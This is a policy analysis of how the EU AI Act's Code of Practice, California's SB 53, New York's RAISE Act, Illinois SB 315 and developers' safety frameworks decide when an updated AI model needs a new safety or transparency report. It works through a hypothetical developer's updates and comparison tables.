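- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

To use the last exemption, the signatory compares the model with a safe reference model. This can be a model that has been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

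The model must then pass a comparison with the reference model for each risk. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, propensities, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The glossary treats these as comparisons of single versions, so a developer can apparently compare an updated version with the one it replaces.

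A similarly safe model also doesn't need independent external evaluation or a public summary of its Model Report. The signatory must still update the report if something materially undermines the justification. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

Industry objected to fixed reporting dates while the Code was still in draft. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that it was "not risk-based" to assess every six months whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The paper warned that safety engineers would spend their time on redundant documents, and called for Model Report updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. *Key Considerations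 on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* likewise argued that some provisions would use up finite risk-management resources without clearly adding value.

The final Code addresses much of this objection. Signatories assess their frameworks every 12 months unless something prompts an earlier assessment, and the six-monthly rule covers only their most capable models. They don't have to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. One of the Code's recitals also says the level of detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk.

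There is also a good argument for keeping a fixed date. If a developer makes ten small updates in six months, none of them material, no single update requires a new Model Report, but together they might have changed the model a great deal. The six-monthly rule covers this case because its exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", without the word "materially". The rule also gives the developer a reason to check the model again, which helps if its monitoring has missed something. The objection to a fixed date is most convincing for a model that has changed slightly and become no more dangerous, and such a model will often qualify as similarly safe.

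### Technical documentation

The Code's transparency chapter covers the two sets of technical documents that providers of ordinary general-purpose models also keep. The *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to update this documentation to reflect relevant changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model". They can use the standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as being for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

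The chapter sets no deadline for updating the documentation. It does give the developer 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, to answer a company that requests additional information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. A company that notices different behaviour after a model update could make such a request to find out what the developer changed.

Signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after they placed the model on the market. Under the lifecycle rule, an update doesn't create a new model, so it presumably doesn't restart this period. If a developer released a model in 2026 and replaced its documentation in 2034, it could discard the old version in 2036, only two years later. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required signatories to keep earlier versions until 10 years after the model was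 withdrawn from the market. That would have been more useful for investigating harm from a late version of a long-lived model.

### The public summary of training content

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider that trains its model on additional data must update its public summary if the new data changes what the summary should contain. Updates are due at six-month intervals, or sooner if the data requires a "materially significant" update. Unlike the Code, the template is mandatory, as the Commission points out in its General FAQ.

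The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It has fields for synthetic data and for human-generated data used in reinforcement learning. Each new version gives its date and links to earlier ones. Data that a model only reads while running doesn't need to appear in the summary unless the model learns from it, so September's browser would not require an update.

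Many small updates won't change the summary either, because it describes data only in broad terms. For text, the provider picks one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. June's 50 million tokens wouldn't move a model that already had 20 trillion into a different range. They would change the summary only if they came from a kind of source it didn't mention. When several versions of a model need different summaries, the provider can describe just the data it added for each version and link to the original summary.

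### An example: an update that improves hacking

Suppose the imaginary developer has signed the Code and now trains its model with reinforcement learning on software security tasks that contractors wrote. The training takes 10^23 FLOP, about 1/1,200 of the original compute. In March the model failed every long hacking exercise. In a quick automated test before release, the new version completes four of twenty.

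In the March report, the developer accepted the cyber risk because the model couldn't complete these exercises, and it listed success at them as a condition that would undermine this conclusion. The new version has now succeeded at them, and its capabilities have changed materially. It also isn't similarly safe, because it scores higher than its predecessor. The developer therefore has to run the full assessment. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it searches early and can't find qualified ones.

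Testing takes four weeks. The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable only if it monitors the model's output for signs of attacks and limits some functions to vetted users. It adds these safeguards, repeats the assessment and approves the updated Model Report on a Monday. It can release the new version on Tuesday, and the AI Office must have access to the report by the following Monday.

| Document | What changes | Deadline | Who sees it |
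|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Test results, safeguards, reasons for going ahead, changelog | Before release | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| Technical documentation for authorities | New training stage, data, compute and test results | No fixed number of days | AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Any of their items that the update affects, such as acceptable uses | No fixed number of days | Those companies |
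| Summary of training content | The contractors' tasks, if the summary doesn't already cover them | Six-month interval, or sooner if materially significant | The public |
| Safety and Security Framework | Its methods, if the new capability shows that they are inadequate | Without undue delay after an assessment | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Risk results and safeguards in general terms | No fixed number of days | The public, if publication is necessary |

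The last row matters most to anyone outside the company and the AI Office. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer could argue that a summary is unnecessary because the AI Office and the evaluators already have what they need to address the cyber risk. The only public mention of the update in its EU documents might then be a sentence about security tasks in the training summary, with no indication that the model had become better at hacking.

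The public therefore depends on the AI Office to notice a poor update. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that this oversight is difficult even with access to the documents. Providers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and their methods, baselines and formats differ so much that results are hard to compare. GovAI also finds limited visibility into how providers respond to new findings after release. Its evidence concerns biology, but the same Code governs Model Report updates about hacking.

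The AI Office has ways to check whether providers document their updates. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models, any of which could alert it to an update that a provider failed to document.

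Providers that haven't signed the Code don't have to follow its deadlines, but the Act still requires them to keep their technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously. According to Orrick, the Commission expects them to explain how they comply by other means, and they may receive more requests for information than signatories do.

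## What does "substantially modified" mean in US state law?

California and New York require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but neither state defines "substantially modified". The EU's Code of Practice is more specific, giving developers a list of reasons to update a Model Report, with deadlines.

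### The wording of SB 53

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code requires the developer to publish the report before or when it deploys the modified version. Counsel Stack (2025), a legal research service, reproduces the section.

Section 22757.11, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, does define "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Giving someone the model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A developer can therefore change a model drastically for its own staff, or send it to outside testers, without publishing a report. The report is due once customers can use the changed version.

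That section defines twelve terms, but "substantially modified" is not one of them. A developer could measure a modification by the compute used, the change in test scores or the change in risk, and the law doesn't specify which measure to use. It also doesn't specify whether ten small updates can add up to a substantial one.

It is also unclear whether a modification has to involve training. In the running example, the developer added a browser and terminal in September without changing the weights. The law defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a system with a terminal is arguably different from one that can only write text. But other definitions treat a model as separate from the software around it. The definition of deploying a model, for example, includes letting others combine it with other software. The developer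 could rely on that distinction to avoid publishing a report in September.

### What each developer has to publish

| Document | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
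| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Required, including how the developer decides that a modification is substantial |
| Summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Not required | Sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Since a system card can serve as the report, a developer that already publishes one with every release may need no extra document.

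Whether an updated model counts as "substantially modified" matters little for a smaller developer, because its June report could repeat its March report almost word for word. An update could significantly change a large developer's risk summaries.

The law doesn't prescribe any tests even for those summaries. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework lets it rely on an earlier assessment after a small update, the June report could summarize the March assessment.

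The developer couldn't present March's 97% refusal rate as a result for the June version, though. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Who decides what is substantial?

Section 22757.12(a)(6) of SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". SB 53 does not define "substantially modified".

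This could mean that developers set the standard themselves, so a developer that wrote down a criterion and followed it would have complied, however few reports it published. But the structure of the law counts against this reading, because smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, yet have the same duty to report substantially modified models. "Substantially modified" must therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on a framework. The word "enough" also suggests a legal standard that the developer is trying to apply.

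On the better reading, a court could find a developer's criterion too lenient. No court appears to have considered the question yet, so in practice the developer's own criterion will determine the outcome in most cases.

That criterion binds the developer that wrote it, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to issue a new report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points. It must issue the report even if the rise came from a cheap update. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague criteria, such as "significant changes in capability", which are much easier to argue about afterwards.

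Developers can also change their criteria. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the text as written, a developer could loosen its criterion on 1 June, release an update without a report on 2 June and publish the new framework on 1 July. It would still have to justify the change publicly, and a court could find that the update was substantial.

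A smaller frontier developer makes the same decision without publishing any criteria. Outsiders can see that it hasn't published a new report, but they can't check its reasons. New York also requires smaller frontier developers to publish reports, but its civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large ones.

### How later training counts towards 10^26 operations

SB 53 uses a similar phrase, "material modifications", for the different purpose of determining whether a model has passed the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. Under Section 22757.11, the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

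Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A year later it adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

After the reinforcement learning, the law covers the model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, points out that post-training can have this effect. Because the model wasn't a frontier model before, the developer would presumably report it as a new one and wouldn't need to decide whether the reinforcement learning was a substantial modification.

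Once a model's training has passed 10^26 operations, the operation count doesn't help decide when a new report is due, because the law doesn't attach a reporting duty to any particular amount of additional training. June's fine-tuning added 3 × 10^20 operations to a model that had already taken 1.2 × 10^26. The model would also remain a frontier model after ten thousand times as much fine-tuning.

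### Does fine-tuning another company's model make someone a frontier developer?

In December, another company fine-tunes the hypothetical model with 6 × 10^22 operations and sells it under its own name. The modified version is still a frontier model because the operation count includes the original training run, but it is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. The obvious reading is that the company must use that much computing power itself. December's company used about 1/1,700 of that amount, so under that reading it would not be a frontier developer.

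The opposite result is arguable, because the specification counts original training and later fine-tuning together. A fine-tuner could therefore be said to have trained a model whose total compute meets the specification, even though another company used nearly all of that compute. But this reading makes the words about what the person "has used" almost pointless. It would also turn anyone who briefly fine-tuned an openly available frontier model into a frontier developer, with a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state.

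Law firms have been careful on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine advises organizations to check whether their own training exceeds, or will exceed, 10^26 operations, which fits the narrower reading. Cooley tells companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the New York law covers them. This advice is sensible while the definition remains untested, but Cooley doesn't argue that a small amount of fine-tuning is enough for the law to apply.

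On the narrower reading, nobody has to publish a transparency report for December's version. The company that modified it isn't a frontier developer, and the original developer neither made the change nor deployed the result.

The outcome could differ if the modifier had already trained a frontier model of its own. Section 22757.12(c) refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model" and doesn't require the model to be the developer's own. A company that was already a frontier developer would therefore seem to need a report for the same fine-tune if the modification was substantial.

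When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the original developer runs the training and hosts the result, so a frontier developer that offers this service is deploying a modified version of its own model. Each version needs a report only if the modification is substantial. A developer with thousands of such customers has a strong reason to address these versions in its framework.

The state threshold is a fixed number of operations, unlike the EU's one-third test. Cursor is probably the provider of Composer 2.5 in the EU, but the model's estimated total of 2 × 10^25 operations is a fifth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California and New York.

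### The same points in New York

New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53.

| Point | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report for a substantially modified model | § 22757.12(c): before or at deployment | § 1421(3): the same |
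| Definition of "substantially modified" | None | None |
| Criteria of large frontier developers | § 22757.12(a)(6): the framework describes how the developer "approaches" the matter | § 1421(1)(f): the framework describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it |
| Later training in the 10^26 count | § 22757.11(i): included | § 1420(9): the same |
| Who is a frontier developer | § 22757.11(h) | § 1420(8): the same |
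| Which models | No express territorial limit | § 1425: models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| General power to make rules | None | § 1429: a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The frameworks and reports that New York requires are nearly identical to California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. The words "in detail" in New York's law give the state a better argument against a vague criterion. A developer that promised a new report after any "significant change" would have described its approach, but it probably would not have described in detail how it decides when a report is needed.

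Two other differences affect fine-tuners. New York defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so if a developer and its partner train a model together, the state could try to add up their compute. New York also exempts academic research on AI models by accredited universities in the state. This exemption is weak evidence that small amounts of fine-tuning count. Universities rarely train models on the scale of 10^26 operations, so they would otherwise have little need for it, but the legislature may have just wanted to reassure researchers.

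The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered some models made with much less compute. According to Cooley, its definition of a frontier model included models derived from one by knowledge distillation. The amendment removed that part of the definition, so a distilled model is now covered only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, like any other model.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the phrase "substantially modified", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that Illinois doesn't define "substantial" either.

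Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of such a model. Because this definition omits California's wording about what the person has used, it is a little easier to argue that the original developer's compute counts too. The narrower reading, which excludes that compute, is still more natural in Illinois, and Latham & Watkins considers the threshold definitions in all three states materially identical (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

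A more important difference is that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency reports, including the duty to report substantially modified models. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, and its report must describe material deviations from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

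Regular audits would let someone outside the company ask why an update didn't get a new report. But because "substantially modified" is undefined, an auditor could more easily catch a developer that ignored its own criterion for the phrase than one whose criterion was too lenient.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers don't need a framework under it until a year later. The section on transparency reports gives no separate start date, so during 2027 Illinois seems to require reports for substantially modified models without requiring anyone to explain how they identify such models. Large developers that comply with California's SB 53 will already have published an explanation under that law.

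### Could a regulator define the phrase?

New York's new office is the most likely source of a definition. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could list the changes that count as substantial, set a numerical threshold or require developers to notify it of smaller updates. Developers usually release the same version of a model across the country, so a New York rule would probably affect when they publish reports elsewhere.

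The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). EconoTimes calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. There is no sign yet of a proposed rule on modifications. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

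California has no agency with a comparable power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators removed this power and replaced it with an annual review by the Department of Technology.

The California Department of Technology's review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "substantially modified". The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027. The department could recommend a clearer rule on whether fine-tuners are frontier developers, or explain which "material modifications" count towards 10^26 operations. Any recommendation would take effect only if the Legislature acted on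 it.

One criterion for the review requires the department to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. This would suit the missing definition of "substantially modified" well, because outsiders who want to know whether an update was substantial currently have to rely largely on the developer's account.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A federal law could make the question irrelevant. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubts such a standard would survive in court without clear authority from Congress.

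In Congress, a bipartisan AI draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June proposes preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

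No federal statute or court order appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. New York was still registering developers in mid-November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect.

### Laws that did define modification

Legislators in California and Colorado have defined similar ideas, in three quite different ways.

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes" the functionality or performance of a generative AI system or service. The definition includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Since January 2026, developers have had to post documentation about their training data before they make such an update publicly available. The law also treats a company that substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer, so it could apply to December's company despite the small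 amount of compute the company used.

SB 53 doesn't include AB 2013's definition, though both are California laws about AI developers, passed a year apart. Legislators could easily have copied it, since the official summary of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, describes AB 2013's duty to document substantial modifications. The omission, together with SB 53's requirement that large developers explain their own approach, suggests that legislators left "substantially modified" open on purpose. A court might still use AB 2013 as a guide to what the words ordinarily mean.

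Under SB 1047, the broader safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would then have been the new model's developer. This resembles the EU's one-third test, except that SB 1047's compute threshold didn't depend on the size of the original model.

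Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that resulted in a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The definition never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

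June's fine-tuning, which was meant to reduce refusals of harmless questions, shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the model now answers most harmless questions, but a repeat of the chemistry test shows refusals of dangerous requests falling from 97% to 80%. The training took 3 × 10^20 operations, which would take about 208 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and cost roughly $600 at $3 an hour.

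| Law | Test | Result for June's update | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | "Substantially modified", undefined | Depends on the developer's criteria, unless a court or regulator disagrees | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| AB 2013 | Material change in functionality or performance | Probably covered, but the developer documents its training data, not the chemistry result | Applies since January 2026 |
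| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Not covered: 1/100,000 of the compute | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | New foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | Not covered, unless the system makes important decisions about people and the update creates such a risk | Repealed in 2026 before taking effect |

If the repeat test had found no change in the chemistry result, AB 2013 would probably still cover the update, because users would notice that the model answered many more harmless questions. Under SB 53, a large developer whose framework covered only dangerous capabilities could reasonably conclude that it didn't need a new report. The developer might reach the same conclusion even with refusals down to 80%, because the update made the model more likely to share its knowledge of chemistry but didn't add to that knowledge.

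## How do developers decide which updates get a new report?

California requires each large frontier developer to explain how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks that address updates, but none of the frameworks gives a number for how much a model has to change before it needs a new report.

### The published criteria

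Google comes closest to defining the legal phrase. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, describes when a later version of a model counts as a "substantial modification" that needs another full assessment of dangerous capabilities. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

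After a round of post-training, Google compares the new version's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that went through a full assessment. If the new version is clearly better, Google may run quick, automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to help confirm that the model is still below the levels at which Google thinks it could do significant or severe harm without safeguards.

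The choice of comparison matters because small gains add up. After ten updates that each raise a hacking score by two points, a model is only two points above its predecessor but 20 points above the version Google last assessed.

But Google's test covers only gains in capability. In the running example, June's fine-tuning reduced refusals of dangerous chemistry requests from 97% to 80%. It didn't make the model more capable in chemistry, so the update wouldn't be a substantial modification under Google's test. The test also determines when Google repeats an assessment, not when it publishes a report. Google presumably intends the test to determine when California requires a new report too, since it uses nearly the same phrase as the law.

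Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties its criteria directly to publication. Meta plans to publish a "preparedness report", as appropriate, when it releases:

- a model that it has pre-trained from scratch
- a significant update that used substantially more total compute than the last version with a report, or that crossed one of Meta's risk thresholds
- an existing model with significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, such as new tools or the ability to process images or speech

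Meta doesn't require a new report for "non-material" fine-tuning or tool integration, even if it increases dangerous capabilities a little. Meta presumes that the modified model has the same risk rating as the original. September's terminal could require a new report, because Meta gives code execution tools as an example of a change that can. June's fine-tuning probably wouldn't, because it used very little compute and taught the model nothing dangerous. But Meta also promises to update an existing report promptly if changed circumstances materially alter its risk assessment, and a fall in refusals might do that.

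Meta has a separate process for limited tests on real users. If a version is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before giving it to a small percentage of users, then publishes the findings later with the report for the wider release. That could be too late under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish the report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model. Meta could reply that such a test is mainly evaluation, which the law doesn't count as deployment.

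OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's designated framework under California's law, but it contains no test for whether a model has been substantially modified. Its criteria for updating reports apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. For those models, OpenAI adopts the Code of Practice's main trigger, which calls for an update when the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. The framework's examples are post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

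OpenAI may well have an internal rule for which updates need a new report in California. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to define "substantial modification" in internal policy. A large developer must also describe its approach publicly.

OpenAI's EU criteria are also looser than the Code of Practice in one respect. The Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly report update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI's criteria require only that the capabilities haven't *materially* changed. June's update changed the model's propensities but not its capabilities, so it would rule out the exemption under the Code but not under OpenAI's framework. For EU purposes, the framework only publicly summarizes a longer document, which may be stricter, and OpenAI's wording doesn't change what the Code requires of signatories.

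Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) identifies the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for SB 53. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a single Risk Report covering all its publicly available models every three to six months.

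Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An update could therefore make a smaller model much better at hacking without requiring an extra analysis, as long as Anthropic had already published an analysis of a larger model that was even better at it.

| Framework | What triggers a new assessment or report | Fixed intervals | Who decides | What it leaves out |
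|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A capability gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | None for models | Internal governance bodies | Gains too small to affect that case; some low-risk releases to trusted testers |
| Meta, version 2 | New pre-training, substantially more compute, a crossed risk threshold, or changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities | None for preparedness reports | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Non-material fine-tuning, scaffolding (software around the model) and tools |
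| OpenAI, May 2026 | For the EU, a materially undermined case for accepting the risks; for California, no criterion | A check every six months for its most capable models | Not specified for report updates | At the six-month check: no material change in capabilities, a more capable model due within a month, or a similarly safe or safer model |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy, version 3.4 | A model significantly more capable than all those already analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Other updates wait for the next Risk Report |

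xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI (2026) calls it a policy for mitigating significant risks). In the previous version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law.

The best comparison for Microsoft and Amazon is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It covers twelve companies and finds that nine, including Microsoft and Amazon, address when or how often they evaluate their models. Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not in the policies METR compared, which predate xAI's current framework. A company can have a testing schedule without having a criterion for publishing a new report.

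### Earlier triggers based on compute and time

Voluntary frameworks used to contain numbers. The main one was a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A developer that finds a training method twice as efficient can get the same result from half the operations, so each operation counts double:

increase in effective compute = increase in compute × increase in efficiency

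Anthropic gives the example of a threefold increase in compute with a threefold improvement in efficiency, which makes a ninefold increase in effective compute.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

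The time limits were necessary because an update adds very little effective compute. June's fine-tuning used 1/400,000 of the compute used to train the original model. Even if a new method had made that fine-tuning a thousand times as efficient, effective compute would have risen by only 0.25%. A three-month limit would have required a new assessment of the March model in June, however little compute the developer had used, and a six-month limit would have required one in September.

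Until October 2024, Anthropic's limit was three months. The company lengthened it because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. In the same revision, it dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer between evaluations and dangerous capability levels, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

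Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It replaced the fourfold trigger with a judgement about whether a model is "significantly more capable", and kept the time limit as the interval between Risk Reports. Reporting at intervals has the advantage of covering every public model, whether or not anyone thinks it has changed. But each report describes the models available on a single date, up to 30 days before publication. If the company released a version just after one such date and withdrew it before the next, neither report would have to cover it.

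Google has also dropped its threshold of a sixfold increase in effective compute. It now checks after each round of post-training, which should catch more updates but makes the outcome depend on what Google considers material.

Developers can combine the two approaches. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after every phase of post-training, and before the developer gives a model new tools or lets new teams use it. Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances then require a full assessment. A developer whose effective compute rose 64-fold would test the model six times under the doubling trigger, rather than three times under a fourfold trigger.

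In METR's template, fixed triggers determine when the developer must check for a change. The developer then judges whether any change is important, so it can dismiss a result as immaterial but can't skip the check. METR offers the template as an illustration of how to meet legal requirements, not as its own recommendation.

### What developers published in 2026

Developers usually publish new documentation when they release a model under a new name. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) described publishing a model card, system card or addendum with each new model family. An addendum supplements an existing card, so it suits a model that differs only slightly from one the company has already documented.

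Google publishes separate model cards even for small variants. In August 2026, its list of recent cards had separate entries for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite and an image variant of 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Google's own definition of a model would require fewer cards, because its framework treats all versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same large training run.

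OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. But Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53 with the release, which OpenAI disputes. The disagreement concerned the company's Preparedness Framework, an older document that OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said a statement in the safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in that framework. California officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

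Developers also edit documents they have already published. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) records 251 modified sentences, detected on 14 July, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Many of the edits corrected spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and ConductAtlas rated the overall change low in severity. Anthropic also added a changelog documenting a 10 July update.

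| Release | What the developer published | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A safety report | New release; OpenAI used the report to clarify its framework |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A system card, then a revised card with a changelog in July | The revision consisted largely of formatting corrections |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Its own model card | New version number |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Its own model card | Smaller variant |
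| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Its own model card | Image variant |

The edits to Anthropic's card show why a changelog is useful. Without one, readers who noticed 251 altered sentences couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic had changed the model, repeated a test or corrected punctuation. A good entry would record which of these had happened and which version of the model each result came from.

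All five of these models have their own names, which makes their documents easy to find. A change to a model that keeps its name is much harder to trace. If the developer publishes nothing, outsiders learn of the change only when they notice different behaviour, as users did after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Counting published reports therefore can't show how many updates went without one.

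### Should developers set the criterion themselves?

Developers know their models best, and they are usually the only ones who can compare two versions before release. They can also change their criteria faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for flexible standards because safety practices are still at an early stage. The company's experience with its three-month limit supports this argument, because the same limit in a statute would have forced Anthropic to keep running hurried evaluations until legislators changed it.

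Even with a numerical threshold, outsiders would still have to trust the developer. Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from published parameter and token counts, but effective compute also depends on how much the developer's methods have improved. The developer knows this better than anyone else and may have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

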